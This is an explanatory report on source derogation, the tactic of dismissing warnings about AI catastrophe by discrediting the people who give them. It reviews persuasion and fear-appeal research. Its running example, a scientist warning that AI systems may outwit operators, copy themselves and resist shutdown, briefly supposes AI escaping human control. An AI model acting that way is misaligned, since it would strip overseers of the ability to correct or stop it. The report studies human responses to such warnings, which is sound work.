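# Attacking the Messenger: Source Derogation as a Response to Unwelcome Warnings about AI Risk

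## What source derogation is

Source derogation means rejecting a message by discrediting the person or organization that sent it. Psychologists class it as a resistance strategy, which is anything people think or do to keep a message from changing their attitudes. Most of the research concerns advertising, health campaigns and politics. The same behavior appears in the public dispute over whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. In this report, "warners" are people who publicly say that it could, and "skeptics" are people who publicly doubt it.

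These warnings are usually about human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, either because an AI system acts against its developers' wishes or because somebody uses one to build a weapon. The warners include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research laid much of the groundwork for modern AI; Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects a superhuman AI to kill everyone; and several nonprofit groups, many of them funded by philanthropists. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Among the skeptics, Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, finds the extinction scenarios far-fetched. The investor Marc Andreessen regards the alarm as an obstacle to progress. The linguist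 Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI companies are already doing. Nearly everyone on both sides has money, a career or a reputation at stake, so an opponent who would rather discuss the speaker than the claim can easily point to a personal interest.

Suppose a computer scientist who runs a small research institute warns on the radio that AI systems may soon outwit their operators, who may then be unable to shut them down. She says governments should stop companies from training larger systems until somebody can show how to control them. Six skeptical listeners respond.

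- "These things run in data centers. Cut the power and they stop." This listener is counterarguing: he takes a point that the scientist made and rebuts it.
- "AI is going to cure diseases that my children would otherwise get." Here the listener recalls a reason for her own view and leaves the scientist's argument alone, which is attitude bolstering.
- "That is wildly exaggerated." This is message derogation, the dismissal of the message itself as exaggerated, distorted or manipulative. The listener does not say which part is wrong.
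- "Her institute lives on donations from people she has frightened." This is source derogation. Nothing in the reply concerns AI.
- One listener hears the topic and changes the station. Psychologists class this as avoidance.
- "It makes me furious that I have to listen to this." This is anger, which researchers usually file under "negative affect".

The distinctions between most of these replies follow rules that psychologists use to classify real ones. Cameron, Jacks and O'Brien (2002), in *An Experimental Examination of Strategies for Resisting Persuasion*, played a speech against the death penalty to students who favored it, and had some of them write down their thoughts. Coders counted a thought as a counterargument if it disagreed with a specific point in the speech, and as bolstering if it gave a reason for the death penalty without addressing the speaker's points. They counted "That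 man is an idiot" as source derogation. They also had a category for assertions of confidence, such as "I'm not going to change my mind", which is not among the replies above, but they had none for message derogation. Albarracín and Karan (2022), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, do separate message derogation from attacks on the source, and give as examples the replies that a message is exaggerated, not credible or personally irrelevant. Ordinary speech often uses closely related words for the two, as when people call a warning "scaremongering" and the person who gave it a "scaremonger".

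### The definition and its three targets

Source derogation means rejecting all or part of a message because of a bad opinion of its sender. In *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, Gillig and Greenwald (1974) made the same distinction, defining a counterargument as a rejection of an argument based on its content and a "discounting response" as a rejection based on its context, for example because the argument comes from a distrusted source. Judges who applied their four categories to participants' written thoughts agreed on 81% of them, compared with 38% expected by chance, so the distinction is workable but not sharp.

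A simple check is to imagine the same warning coming from someone else. The reply about cutting the power works equally well, or badly, against anyone who says that operators might lose control, but the reply about donations no longer applies if the speaker is a retired physicist with no institute to fund.

An attack on a source can target competence, honesty or independence. A listener could say that the scientist on the radio has not built an AI system in twenty years (competence), knows her claims are inflated (honesty), or depends on alarm for her income (independence). The division has some experimental support. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) describes a 1977 experiment by M. J. Smith in which participants who had read a threatening message rated its source lower on expertness, trustworthiness and objectiveness. Many researchers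 use only two dimensions. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) defines credibility as perceived expertise and trustworthiness, and counts a conflict of interest under trustworthiness.

In the AI dispute, a source's independence is a separate question from its honesty. A conflict of interest is a stake that could bias what a source says, whether or not it does, so a sincere person can have one. A motive attack alleges a hidden interest in money, power or ideology, and such attacks tend to shift between questioning a source's independence and questioning its honesty. For example, "she is paid to say this" is a remark about her income, but many people who hear it come to take it as an accusation of lying.

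Source derogation is close to what philosophers call by an older name, the *ad hominem* argument, which Oswald and Hart, in *Trust Based on Bias*, place among the fallacies that concern the reliability of sources. The term "source derogation" describes how a person responds to a message, whether or not the response is justified.

### Four clusters of strategies, three motives

The communication and marketing researchers Fransen, Smit and Verlegh brought scattered findings on resistance to persuasion into one scheme. They sort the ways people resist into four clusters and propose three motives: a feeling that the message threatens their freedom, reluctance to change, and concern about being deceived. The first motive produces reactance, an urge to restore the threatened freedom.

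| Cluster | What the person does | Proposed motives |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Stays away from the message: leaves the room, changes the channel, pays no attention | Any of the three, if the person sees the message coming |
| Contesting | Challenges the content, the source or the persuasive tactics | Concern about deception; threatened freedom |
| Biased processing | Takes the message in but gives the unwelcome parts little weight, or decides that the danger applies to other people | Reluctance to change |
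| Empowerment | Strengthens the existing view: recalls reasons for it, thinks of others who share it, asserts confidence | Reluctance to change; threatened freedom |

Source derogation belongs to the contesting cluster, as does counterarguing. The listener who calls the warning "exaggerated" is also contesting it, and if he had called it "manipulative", he would have been contesting its tactics. Anger has no cluster of its own. Fransen and colleagues treat it as part of reactance, while Cameron and colleagues count it as a separate strategy.

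Concern about deception can lead people to attack the source of a message. People dislike being fooled. When they suspect that a message is meant to fool them, they look for reasons not to trust it, and the sender is an obvious place to start. Over the years people also learn how persuaders operate, and a message that reminds them of this makes them wonder about the sender's motives. They become more suspicious when the message asks for something that would benefit the sender. Suspicion can also spread to other senders, as when people deceived by one advertiser become warier of unrelated advertisers. Listeners who find a reason for distrust can dismiss the whole message as untruthful. On this account, the donations reply comes from a listener who asked who gains from the warning and decided that the sender does.

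People can also respond this way when they feel their freedom is threatened. Forceful wording that leaves listeners no choice tends to provoke reactance, and a demand that governments stop companies from doing something could well provoke it in someone who likes the companies' products.

Reluctance to change is oddly missing from the contesting row, since people usually explain attacks on the messenger as unwillingness to give up a belief. Albarracín and Karan are closer to this everyday view. They write that hearers who derogate a source can strengthen their original attitudes and avoid the discomfort of holding conflicting ones. Fransen and colleagues partly agree, saying that a person who rejects a message as deceptive no longer has to question existing beliefs. They also cite work by Lisa Sinclair and Ziva Kunda in which people resisted a threatening message by calling up a negative stereotype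 of its sender, which looks more like self-protection than a search for the truth. It may be impossible to tell from a reply alone which motive is behind it. The scheme doesn't settle the question either, because Fransen and colleagues knew of no study that had tested its links between motives and strategies, and offered them as propositions for others to test.

### Less work than an argument

People also attack the sender because it is easy. Wright (1973), in *The Cognitive Processes Mediating Acceptance of Advertising*, modeled the influence of advertising through the thoughts people have in response to it. According to Fransen and colleagues, Wright regards source derogation as a low-effort alternative to counterarguing, because the hearer has to process only one cue, the source. To rebut the scientist on the radio properly, a listener would have to know whether an AI system could copy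 itself to other machines and how soon its operators would notice. He can dismiss her with one fact about her donors, and he can use the same fact to dismiss her next warning.

*Mediating Processes for Source Credibility Effects in Advertising* (Hastak and Park, 1989) sets out the theory that best explains why people judge a message by its source. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo had proposed that people examine a message's arguments when they have both the motivation and the ability to do so. Those who lack either rely on simple cues, such as the rule that experts deserve trust. Most people cannot check a claim about how an AI system behaves in training, however much they care about it, so on this theory the speaker's identity should strongly influence them.

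Gillig and Greenwald's experiments fit the idea. They played participants a talk disputing an accepted medical belief, such as the value of an annual checkup, and gave half of them a set of rebuttals beforehand. Then they replayed the talk in twelve segments and asked people to write down what they had thought at each one the first time. When the source had low credibility, participants who had received no rebuttals most often responded by discounting, while those who had received them most often counterargued. People without arguments apparently discounted the source instead. But the experimenters had themselves supplied the grounds for distrust, in some versions by introducing the speaker as a "nature therapist" opposed to modern medicine, so the result does not show that people who lack arguments look for reasons to distrust a source.

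Other evidence is mixed. If uninvolved audiences judge by the source to save effort, they should report more thoughts about the source and fewer about the message. Hastak and Park found one experiment that confirmed only the prediction about the message and another that confirmed only the prediction about the source. They also point out that careful hearers may weigh facts about the source as one more argument. Some source derogation also takes considerable effort, as when a reporter spends a month tracing an institute's donors.

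### Defense and tactic

So far the hearer has attacked the source to protect his own opinion, which is derogation as a defense. Derogation can also be a tactic, in which a third party supplies the attack for other people to use. Fransen and colleagues note that early persuasion studies treated source derogation as a tactic a communicator uses to weaken an opponent's message, and only later studies treated it as a thought that occurs to the audience.

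Derogation used as a tactic need not have the same causes as derogation used as a defense. A columnist who coins a dismissive name for AI warners may not feel threatened by them. He may want to win a policy fight, entertain his readers or please an editor, and he may never have considered the warning seriously enough to need protection from it. But some of his readers do find the warning disturbing, and they can defend themselves against it by repeating the name, which takes even less effort than finding a fact about a donor.

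Source derogation can also be a tactic that serves a good cause. Ecker and colleagues studied it as a remedy for misinformation. In one of their invented news stories, a health researcher promotes a blood-pressure drug as a treatment for menopause symptoms, and a gynecologist replies that the researcher failed to disclose funding from the drug's maker. Readers had no prior opinion of the drug to protect, but the gynecologist gave them a reason to distrust the researcher's claim.

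Some studies mix the two. In their main experiment, Cameron and colleagues had one group of students copy out insults to the speaker that someone else had written, on the pretext of collecting handwriting samples. Such studies can show what a supplied attack does to an opinion, but not how often people would think of one unprompted. To measure that, researchers use thought-listing, in which people write down what went through their minds during a message and coders sort the thoughts, though this method reveals nothing about why a columnist chose his words.

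### Hard cases

A newspaper might accurately report that a company with an interest in AI regulation funds the scientist's institute. The report alone is not source derogation, because it does not reject her warning, and a reader could believe it and still find her argument sound. It becomes source derogation when somebody uses it as a reason to dismiss her warning, even though it is true. The gynecologist in the menopause story is an example of source derogation, because the story also states that readers should disregard the researcher's claim.

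An insult sometimes comes with a good argument: "Cut the power and they stop, as anyone who wasn't selling a book would know." The rebuttal holds without the second half, so the speaker is counterarguing as well as insulting the source. Such sentences are hard to code. Cameron and colleagues gave each thought a single code and put mixed ones in whichever category seemed most representative, so some insults are not counted. The insult may influence an audience more than the argument does, and the sentence then works as a derogation tactic whatever the speaker intended.

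People can also reject a message first and then insult the speaker because of it. One of the statements that Cameron and colleagues wrote for their students calls the speaker stupid on the ground that no intelligent person would argue as he did. By the strict definition this is not source derogation, because the low opinion of the speaker follows from rejecting the message, although every coder would record it as such. It may become source derogation later, if that low opinion is then used as a reason to reject the speaker's next message.

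Refusing to listen to a known liar before he gives his message is avoidance, since there is nothing yet to reject. A person who hears the liar out and disbelieves him because of his record is derogating the source, specifically his honesty, and this may be entirely sensible.

When the head of an AI company warns of extinction, critics often reply that he would stop building the technology if he believed it. This reply attacks his sincerity and leaves open whether the technology is dangerous, though it cites evidence and sounds like a rebuttal. It would have no force against a professor who gave the same warning but built nothing.

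## How often people attack the source, and whether it works

In laboratory studies, people who dislike a message mostly rebut it or recall reasons for their own view. These results give little support to the common belief that people often attack the messenger instead of arguing, as they might if attacking took less effort than answering. Personal attacks look far more common on social media. The few studies that have tested whether an attack protects the attacker's opinion found little sign that it does.

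### What people say they do, and what they do

Jacks and Cameron (2003), in *Strategies for Resisting Persuasion*, ran four studies that compared people's descriptions of their behavior with their actual behavior. They first asked participants to write an essay about how they respond when someone challenges their views. The responses they described included source derogation, counterarguing, attitude bolstering, anger, avoiding contrary information, and thinking of other people who agree. Some also said they told themselves that nothing could change their minds, a strategy the researchers had not expected.

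In the next two studies, participants rated how likely they would be to use each of these seven strategies to defend their views on abortion or the death penalty. They strongly preferred counterarguing and attitude bolstering, and rated source derogation and anger lowest. Cameron and colleagues report that participants thought source derogation was relatively ineffective. Those who scored high on social desirability, the wish to make a good impression, were especially averse to it.

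In their fourth study, Jacks and Cameron gave participants a persuasive message about the death penalty and asked them to list their thoughts. This time source derogation was among the most frequent responses, along with counterarguing and attitude bolstering. So people either misjudge how readily they attack a speaker or prefer not to admit it. This is the best laboratory evidence for the common complaint that people attack the messenger, but it supports only the claim that they do so often, since the same group also produced plenty of arguments.

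Cameron and colleagues got a much lower count on the same topic. Of the thirty or so students who listed their thoughts after the four-minute speech, 88% wrote at least one thought that bolstered their own attitude and 50% wrote at least one counterargument. Only 9.4% (three people, once each) derogated the source. Two people expressed anger. With a group this small, the true rate of source derogation could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 24%.

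The speaker's expertise probably doesn't explain the gap. Cameron and colleagues introduced their speaker as a professor of sociology, which gave people little to attack, but Jacks and Cameron varied the expertise of their source and found that it made no significant difference. Chance may account for much of the gap, because Jacks and Cameron's count was also small, with only 109 relevant responses in the thought lists from their fourth study.

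### What the laboratory counts miss

Thought-listing probably undercounts source derogation. Participants may assume that a researcher who asks for their thoughts wants only thoughts about the message, and leave out the rest. Cameron and colleagues raise this problem about assertions of confidence. Participants had said they would be fairly likely to respond that way, yet only six of the 109 responses asserted confidence. Participants could also leave out a passing insult to the source, such as "what an idiot", for the same reason.

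Social desirability biases the results in the same direction. People who think insults are a poor way to defend an opinion have a reason not to write one on a form for a psychologist. Rating scales don't solve this, since people can shade their ratings as easily as their written answers. Asking for thoughts may also prompt some participants to come up with arguments they didn't think of during the speech, which would inflate the count of counterarguments.

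Cameron and colleagues recruited introductory psychology students, and 66 of the 72 in their main experiment were women. Students listening to a tape in a laboratory have no audience to impress by insulting the speaker. They have also heard the usual arguments about the death penalty, so they have replies ready. Most people who hear that an AI system might escape its operators' control have no ready replies, and Gillig and Greenwald's participants discounted a distrusted source more when they lacked rebuttals. Source derogation may therefore be more common in response to AI warnings than in response to a speech about executions, though we can't conclude that from these studies.

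Researchers have published few recent laboratory figures on how often people attack the source, even when they have collected the data. In *The role of individual differences in resistance to persuasion on memory* (2023), participants watched a video for or against abortion rights and rated how likely they were to respond in each of eight ways. The researchers analyzed only the ratings for counterarguing and tuning out contrary arguments. They had included the other items as filler to disguise the study's purpose.

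### Attacks on social media

Outside the laboratory, the best recent count concerns climate change. In *Augmented CARDS*, Rojas, Algra-Maschio and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to sort "contrarian" tweets, which dispute climate science or climate policy, by the kind of claim they make. They ran it on more than five million climate tweets from the second half of 2022. The model classified over half of the contrarian claims as either attacks on people and organizations on the other side or allegations of a conspiracy.

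The model is not very reliable at detecting attacks on climate actors. When tested on 2,607 tweets that climate experts had labeled by hand, it scored 53.5 for this category on a measure of accuracy where 100 is perfect. The experts' labels are a better guide. The experts judged 1,558 of the tweets contrarian, and 498 of those (32%) attacked climate actors, by far the most common category. Another 200 (13%) alleged a conspiracy. The most common claim about the climate itself, that the warming is natural, accounted for 154. Rojas and colleagues note that the mix differs on blogs and think-tank websites, where their original training material came from, so where people write seems to matter.

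A third is far more than three students in thirty-odd, but the two figures measure different things. Cameron and colleagues counted people who had all heard the same speech, and asked them to report everything that went through their minds. Rojas and colleagues counted tweets, which show only what people chose to publish, and many of them may not have been replies to anything. Somebody who thinks of two counterarguments and an insult may post only the insult, because it is shorter and gets more attention. A few prolific users can also post a large share of the tweets.

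*Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) reports an even higher figure. The study examined 100 replies that corrected false claims on five contentious topics. In half of them, a person made the correction directly, and in the other half, the person called on Grok, the chatbot built into X, to make it. Within 24 hours, 72% of the direct corrections had drawn at least one *ad hominem* attack.

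A single insult is enough to put a correction in the 72%, so the share of replies that are insults could be much smaller. If each correction receives 20 replies, and each reply independently has a 6% chance of being an insult, the chance of at least one insult is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%. A rate of source derogation as low as the one in the laboratory could therefore produce Caramancion's result. It would also explain why people who speak in public feel that everyone attacks them, because they see all the replies and the few insults stand out.

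None of the Grok corrections drew an attack. If people attacked the source only because they had no answer to the correction, they could have attacked Grok too, or the company that built it. Perhaps some of the abuse on X is meant to hurt or embarrass a person rather than to resist a message. However, Caramancion did not assign the corrections at random, so the people who called on Grok may have differed from the others in ways that made them less likely to be attacked.

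Much less is known about how people respond to warnings about AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, which features long interviews with scientists and technology executives. The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When the researchers paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, mainly because the speakers had different forecasts and causal beliefs. Yann LeCun, for example, argued that a personal AI assistant would block manipulative messages from other AI systems much as a spam filter does, and that new technologies have always produced countermeasures. Both points are counterarguments to a warning that could be made regardless of who gave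 it.

So prominent skeptics do offer arguments, at least in long interviews. The study is a poor test of how often they attack warners, though, because Koçak and colleagues sorted premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal beliefs and values. A remark that warners want funding would count as a factual or causal premise, and an insult without an argument might not appear at all. Podcast guests are also an unusual group. To learn how ordinary listeners respond, researchers would need to code a large sample of public comments on AI warnings, with separate categories for rebuttals and attacks on the speaker. There seems to be no such count.

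### Does it protect an opinion?

In their main experiment, Cameron and colleagues tried to measure the effect of each strategy by assigning students to use it. After the speech, each of the 72 students copied out four prepared sentences of one kind. One group copied insults, other groups copied sentences for each of the other strategies, and a control group copied neutral remarks, such as that the speaker sounded as if he was in his fifties. The students then rated the death penalty again. The table shows the average drop in their support on a nine-point scale, adjusted for how much they agreed with the sentences they had copied. A larger number means the speech persuaded them more.

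| Sentences copied | Average attitude change | Standard error | Reliably different from control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral remarks (control) | 3.43 | 0.56 | |
| Counterarguments | 2.66 | 0.56 | No |
| Source derogation | 2.37 | 0.56 | No |
| Attitude bolstering | 1.61 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Assertions of confidence | 1.40 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Anger | 0.89 | 0.55 | Yes |

Students who copied angry sentences gave up less than one point, while those who copied insults gave up more than two. The groups had only about twelve members each, which is too few to conclude that anger works and insults don't. The source-derogation group moved 1.06 points less than the control group. Based on the standard errors, a rough 95% range for that difference runs from half a point more movement than the control group to 2.6 points less, which includes both no effect and an effect as large as that of anger. The gap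 between source derogation and attitude bolstering, 0.76 points, is no bigger than its standard error. The experiment didn't show that insults protect an opinion, but it didn't rule that out either.

Cameron and colleagues are cautious for other reasons. Copying counterarguments did not protect the students either, although most earlier research had found counterarguing effective. The researchers suspected that copying interfered with the replies students would have thought of themselves. They therefore compared these students with those who had only heard the speech and listed their thoughts. That group moved 0.90 points, significantly less than those who copied insults, counterarguments or neutral remarks. The more counterarguments and bolstering thoughts these students listed, the less the speech moved them. Too few had derogated the speaker for the researchers to test whether doing so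 helped.

Another problem was the speaker, whom eleven students in a pilot test had rated 6.21 out of 7 on qualities such as credibility and knowledge. They had rated his speech 7.20 out of 9. The copied sentences called him ignorant, closed-minded and "a complete idiot". Cameron and colleagues thought that such insults did not fit a professor and so gave the students no good reason to reject what he said. They still expected source derogation to work at least some of the time, perhaps against a weak message or a speaker without expertise. The insults also came with no supporting facts, and none alleged that he stood to gain from his position, so the experiment provides little evidence about attacks on a speaker's motives that cite a real donor.

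Valli and Nai (2022), in *Let Me Think about It*, avoided the copying problem by letting people resist in their own way and asking them about it afterward. They recruited 528 Americans online and asked their opinion of a proposal that parties put forward women in at least 30% of contested congressional races. Each participant then read a senator's statement arguing the opposite side, answered questions about eight resistance strategies, and gave their opinion again. About 38% moved toward the senator's position, 46% did not move, and 16% moved further from it.

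Participants who reported more counterarguing changed their minds less, by 0.37 points on the eleven-point opinion scale for each additional point on the seven-point counterarguing scale. The figure for source derogation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Anger had no measurable effect, unlike in the copying experiment. Bolstering was associated with slightly more persuasion, though that could be chance. The researchers also averaged all eight strategies into an index of total resistance. The model predicted that people at the bottom of this index would move 2.67 points toward the senator and that people at the top would move 0.9 points away. Valli and Nai concluded that overall effort matters more than any single strategy.

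The numbers support this conclusion less strongly than they seem to. The index runs from 0 to 1, so its coefficient of −3.47 is the difference between the least and the most resistance possible. The coefficient of 0.37 for counterarguing covers only one step on a scale with six steps. Over the whole scale, counterarguing comes to about 2.2 points, well over half the effect of the index that includes it. The same calculation gives about 0.3 for source derogation. The eight separate strategies also explained more of the variation in opinion change (21%) than the index did (15%). A simpler reading is that counterarguing accounted for much of the effect and source derogation for almost none.

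Valli and Nai may not have measured source derogation at all. They asked participants whether the senator was trustworthy, credible and highly expert, and counted low ratings as derogation. But someone who has never heard of the senator and has read one short statement could honestly give a middling or low rating without using it to dismiss the statement. The average was 3.72 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint, which looks more like indifference than hostility. Valli and Nai also did not ask participants whether they had rejected the statement because of their opinion of the senator.

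Valli and Nai probably also counted some real source derogation as suspicion of persuasive tactics. One item on their suspicion scale was that the senator had tried to manipulate the audience, which many people would call an attack on the senator's honesty. Participants who scored high on that scale tended to score high on source derogation too (a correlation of 0.51), and each step up in suspicion went with 0.21 points less persuasion. Since the analysis estimated each strategy's contribution with the others held constant, the figure of 0.05 for source derogation leaves out whatever the two had in common. Dislike of the senator may have had a larger effect on persuasion than that figure suggests, if it took the form of suspicion about the senator's intentions.

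Valli and Nai list further limitations. Their check did not confirm that participants saw the statement as conflicting with their own view, so many of them may have had little to resist. The study also can't establish cause, because participants chose their own strategies. People may attack a speaker when they have already run out of arguments, which would make source derogation look useless even if it helped them a little.

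Across the three studies, counterarguing protected people's opinions fairly consistently when they came up with the arguments themselves. The results for bolstering and anger varied between studies. Source derogation never showed a reliable benefit, including in Jacks and Cameron's fourth study, which measured it with both thought lists and a rating scale. All three studies used messages that most participants could understand and answer, so they don't show whether attacking the source helps people who cannot follow the argument.

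### Certainty after dismissing a source

People who resist a challenge to an opinion may hold it more or less strongly afterwards, and a measure of attitude change does not detect this. Cameron and colleagues suggest that assertions of confidence work partly by making people more certain of their views, citing research by the psychologists Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty. Tormala and Petty propose that people notice when they have resisted an attempt to persuade them and consider what this implies about their opinion. If they resisted a strong argument, they conclude that they are probably right, but resisting a weak one gives them little reason to think so, because a weak argument might have failed against a mistaken opinion too.

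They tested this on students who read a proposal for compulsory final exams. All saw the same text, but the experimenters told some that it contained the university's strongest arguments and others that its arguments were weak. The two groups were equally opposed to the proposal. Those who thought they had resisted strong arguments rated their certainty at 6.16 on average, compared with 5.10 in a control group that had read an unrelated article. Those who thought the arguments were weak averaged 4.33, which was not reliably different from the control group. In a follow-up, students who believed they had resisted a strong message also resisted a second one with new arguments, while those who believed the first message was weak were persuaded by the second as much as the control group was.

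The source's expertise has a similar effect. In two further experiments, Tormala and Petty had people argue against a message from a source with either high or low expertise. Arguing against the expert made people more certain of their own view and brought their intentions closer to it, while arguing against the inexpert source did not change their certainty. Certainty rose only among people who thought carefully about the message.

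This suggests that a skeptic who thinks everyone who warns about AI is a crank or a fundraiser can reject a hundred warnings without becoming more confident in his view, because he doesn't believe any of them came from a credible source. A skeptic who considers the warners serious scientists, and still finds their arguments weak, should become more confident. The first skeptic might then be more open to persuasion when a warning comes from somebody he respects. This is an inference, because the experimenters told participants how expert the source was and participants argued against the message, but nobody asked them to discredit the source themselves.

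In related experiments, people even became less certain after resisting a message from a source in the minority, but only when the experimenters led them to believe that they had rejected the message because of the source's minority status and that this was an illegitimate reason. Jacks and Cameron's participants seemed to regard attacking a speaker as a rather disreputable way to defend an opinion, so some people who catch themselves doing it might have similar doubts. A listener who considers the scientist's donors a good reason to disbelieve her would not. He may also avoid the other danger, a warning from someone he respects, by losing respect for anyone who gives one.

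## Threat, fear and the rejection of warnings

People often say that listeners attack a messenger because the warning frightens them. Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns. They have usually measured whether people follow the advice, only sometimes whether they dismiss the message, and seldom what they think of the sender. The clearest experimental evidence that a message can lower people's opinion of its source comes from messages that threatened people's freedom to form their own views, and such messages need not be frightening.

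### Threats to safety, freedom and identity

When the scientist on the radio says that operators may lose control of AI systems, she is telling her listeners about a threat to their safety. If she adds that nobody has any business disagreeing with her, she also threatens their freedom to decide for themselves. Her warning may also threaten the identity of listeners who build AI systems for a living, or whose friends all see technology as progress, because they would have to think less of themselves or their group if they accepted it.

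In a 1977 experiment, M. J. Smith varied how strongly a message threatened participants' freedom to hold their own opinion, and how good its arguments were. He also compared people who initially agreed with the message with people who disagreed. The high-threat version lowered ratings of the source's trustworthiness, objectivity and expertness, most of all among people who initially disagreed.

One would expect this from reactance, the urge to restore a threatened freedom. But neither the threat nor participants' initial opinions affected how far they changed their minds. Only the quality of the arguments did. Participants apparently disliked a pushy source but let the message persuade them anyway. That falls short of source derogation, which requires rejecting the message. Some of the lower ratings may also have been fair, since a speaker who insists that her audience has no choice gives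 them reason to doubt her objectivity, though hardly her expertise.

The experiments most relevant to identity involve personal criticism. Lisa Sinclair and Ziva Kunda found that people criticized by a woman thought their evaluator less competent than people criticized by a man did. They found no such difference among people who were praised. Warnings about AI seldom criticize a listener personally, but an engineer who hears that his work may kill people could easily take it as personal criticism.

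Researchers have long suggested that a threat to safety can also lead people to attack the messenger. *Appeal to fear in health care* reports that in 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach listed aggression toward the communicator among the reactions to topics that make people anxious. But there is less direct evidence for this effect than for the effects of other threats, because later researchers concentrated on other ways people dismiss a frightening message. The theory that guided much of their work explains this focus.

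### The extended parallel process model

The communication researcher Kim Witte introduced the extended parallel process model in her 1992 paper *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger to persuade people to follow a recommendation. To explain why some fear appeals succeed and others fail, Witte proposed that people make two judgments in sequence.

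People who receive a warning first appraise the threat by asking how bad the danger is (its severity) and how likely it is to affect them (their susceptibility). If either seems low, they lose interest and the message has no effect. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 American health and environmental officials advised some 80 million households to test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but few people responded, because they thought that radon was not very serious and that their own homes had less of it than average.

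If the threat seems large enough, people then appraise efficacy, which also has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended remedy works, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. For example, a person might believe that sunscreen prevents skin cancer and that he will remember to use it. When a message contains nothing about efficacy, people rely on their experience and earlier beliefs.

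Their response depends on how the two appraisals compare. As long as efficacy seems greater than the threat, people engage in danger control, thinking about the danger and taking steps to reduce it. Once the threat seems greater than anything they can do about it, they switch to fear control and try to reduce their fear instead. Witte calls the point where they switch the critical point. In her account, the size of the threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or their fear.

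Suppose a listener hears the radio scientist and decides that AI systems might escape control in two hundred years. He does nothing, as with radon. If she convinces him that it could happen while his children are young, he will wonder whether her proposed limits on training would work and whether he could help bring them about. If he thinks so, he may write to his representative. If he thinks companies will ignore any law and nobody will read his letter, more detail about the catastrophe will only make him more likely to stop listening or decide that she is exaggerating.

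The critical point is also a weakness of the theory. Witte says people weigh threat against efficacy subjectively, which makes the balance hard to observe. If a terrifying message succeeds, a defender of the model can say that efficacy must have exceeded threat, and if it fails, that threat must have exceeded efficacy. Researchers can test the model only if they manipulate both, or measure both before they look at the outcome.

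### Exaggeration, manipulation and the source

Witte defines rejection of a message as defensive avoidance, denial or perceived manipulation. In defensive avoidance, a person stops thinking about the subject. Denial includes playing down the danger, and researchers often measure it by asking whether a message is exaggerated, which makes it a form of message derogation. Perceived manipulation is the belief that the message is meant to manipulate one's feelings, and Witte treats it as a sign of reactance. All three belong to fear control, so in the model they appear only after a person has judged the threat high and efficacy low.

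None of them requires thinking poorly of the sender. A patient who finds his doctor's warning exaggerated may still consider her an excellent doctor who worries too much.

Perceived manipulation is closer to source derogation because it implies that someone is doing the manipulating, but it is still a judgment about one message. A parent may see that a road-safety film is designed to upset teenagers, yet approve of the tactic and trust the police force that made it. Perceived manipulation also does not cover attacks on a source's competence. It can lead to source derogation if a listener concludes that the speaker is dishonest and uses this to dismiss whatever she says next.

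Researchers have not always distinguished criticism of a message from criticism of its source. Roberto, Zhou and Hommadova Lu, in *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy*, define message derogation as criticism of either one. But their example questionnaire item is that online information about the coronavirus "is exaggerated", and that information came from thousands of sources. A high score on such a scale is weak evidence of how people regard any particular messenger.

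### What the meta-analyses found

Four meta-analyses, which pool results across experiments, are relevant to the model. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) examined defensive responses as well as persuasion. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that measured actual behavior and tested every combination of threat and efficacy levels (a full factorial design), and only six studies qualified. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) included a much broader set of studies. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated self-efficacy from response efficacy.

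Most results are values of *d*, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. A *d* of 0.29 means that the average person who saw the more frightening message ended up closer to its recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group.

| Meta-analysis | Outcomes and size | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | Persuasion and defensive responses | Strong fear appeals with high-efficacy messages changed behavior most; strong fear appeals with low-efficacy messages produced the most defensive responses |
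| Peters and colleagues | Behavior; 6 studies | Threat worked only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31); efficacy worked only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71) |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Attitudes, intentions and behavior; 248 samples, 27,372 people | *d* = 0.29 overall; 0.43 with an efficacy statement, 0.21 without |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Intentions and behavior; 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | *d* = 0.31 overall; 0.35 with information that the remedy works, 0.18 without any |

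Witte and Allen's result is the most direct support for the fear-control half of the model. They counted defensive responses such as avoidance and reactance, so their result does not show that people also thought worse of whoever sent the message.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals backfired. They also tested an older theory that people become defensive and derogate a message when it frightens them too much. In the 21 samples that allowed a proper test, highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (*d* = −0.05, with a 95% range from −0.34 to 0.24). However, these comparisons are based on what the messages depicted, not on how frightened people felt, which was measured in only 71 of the 248 samples.

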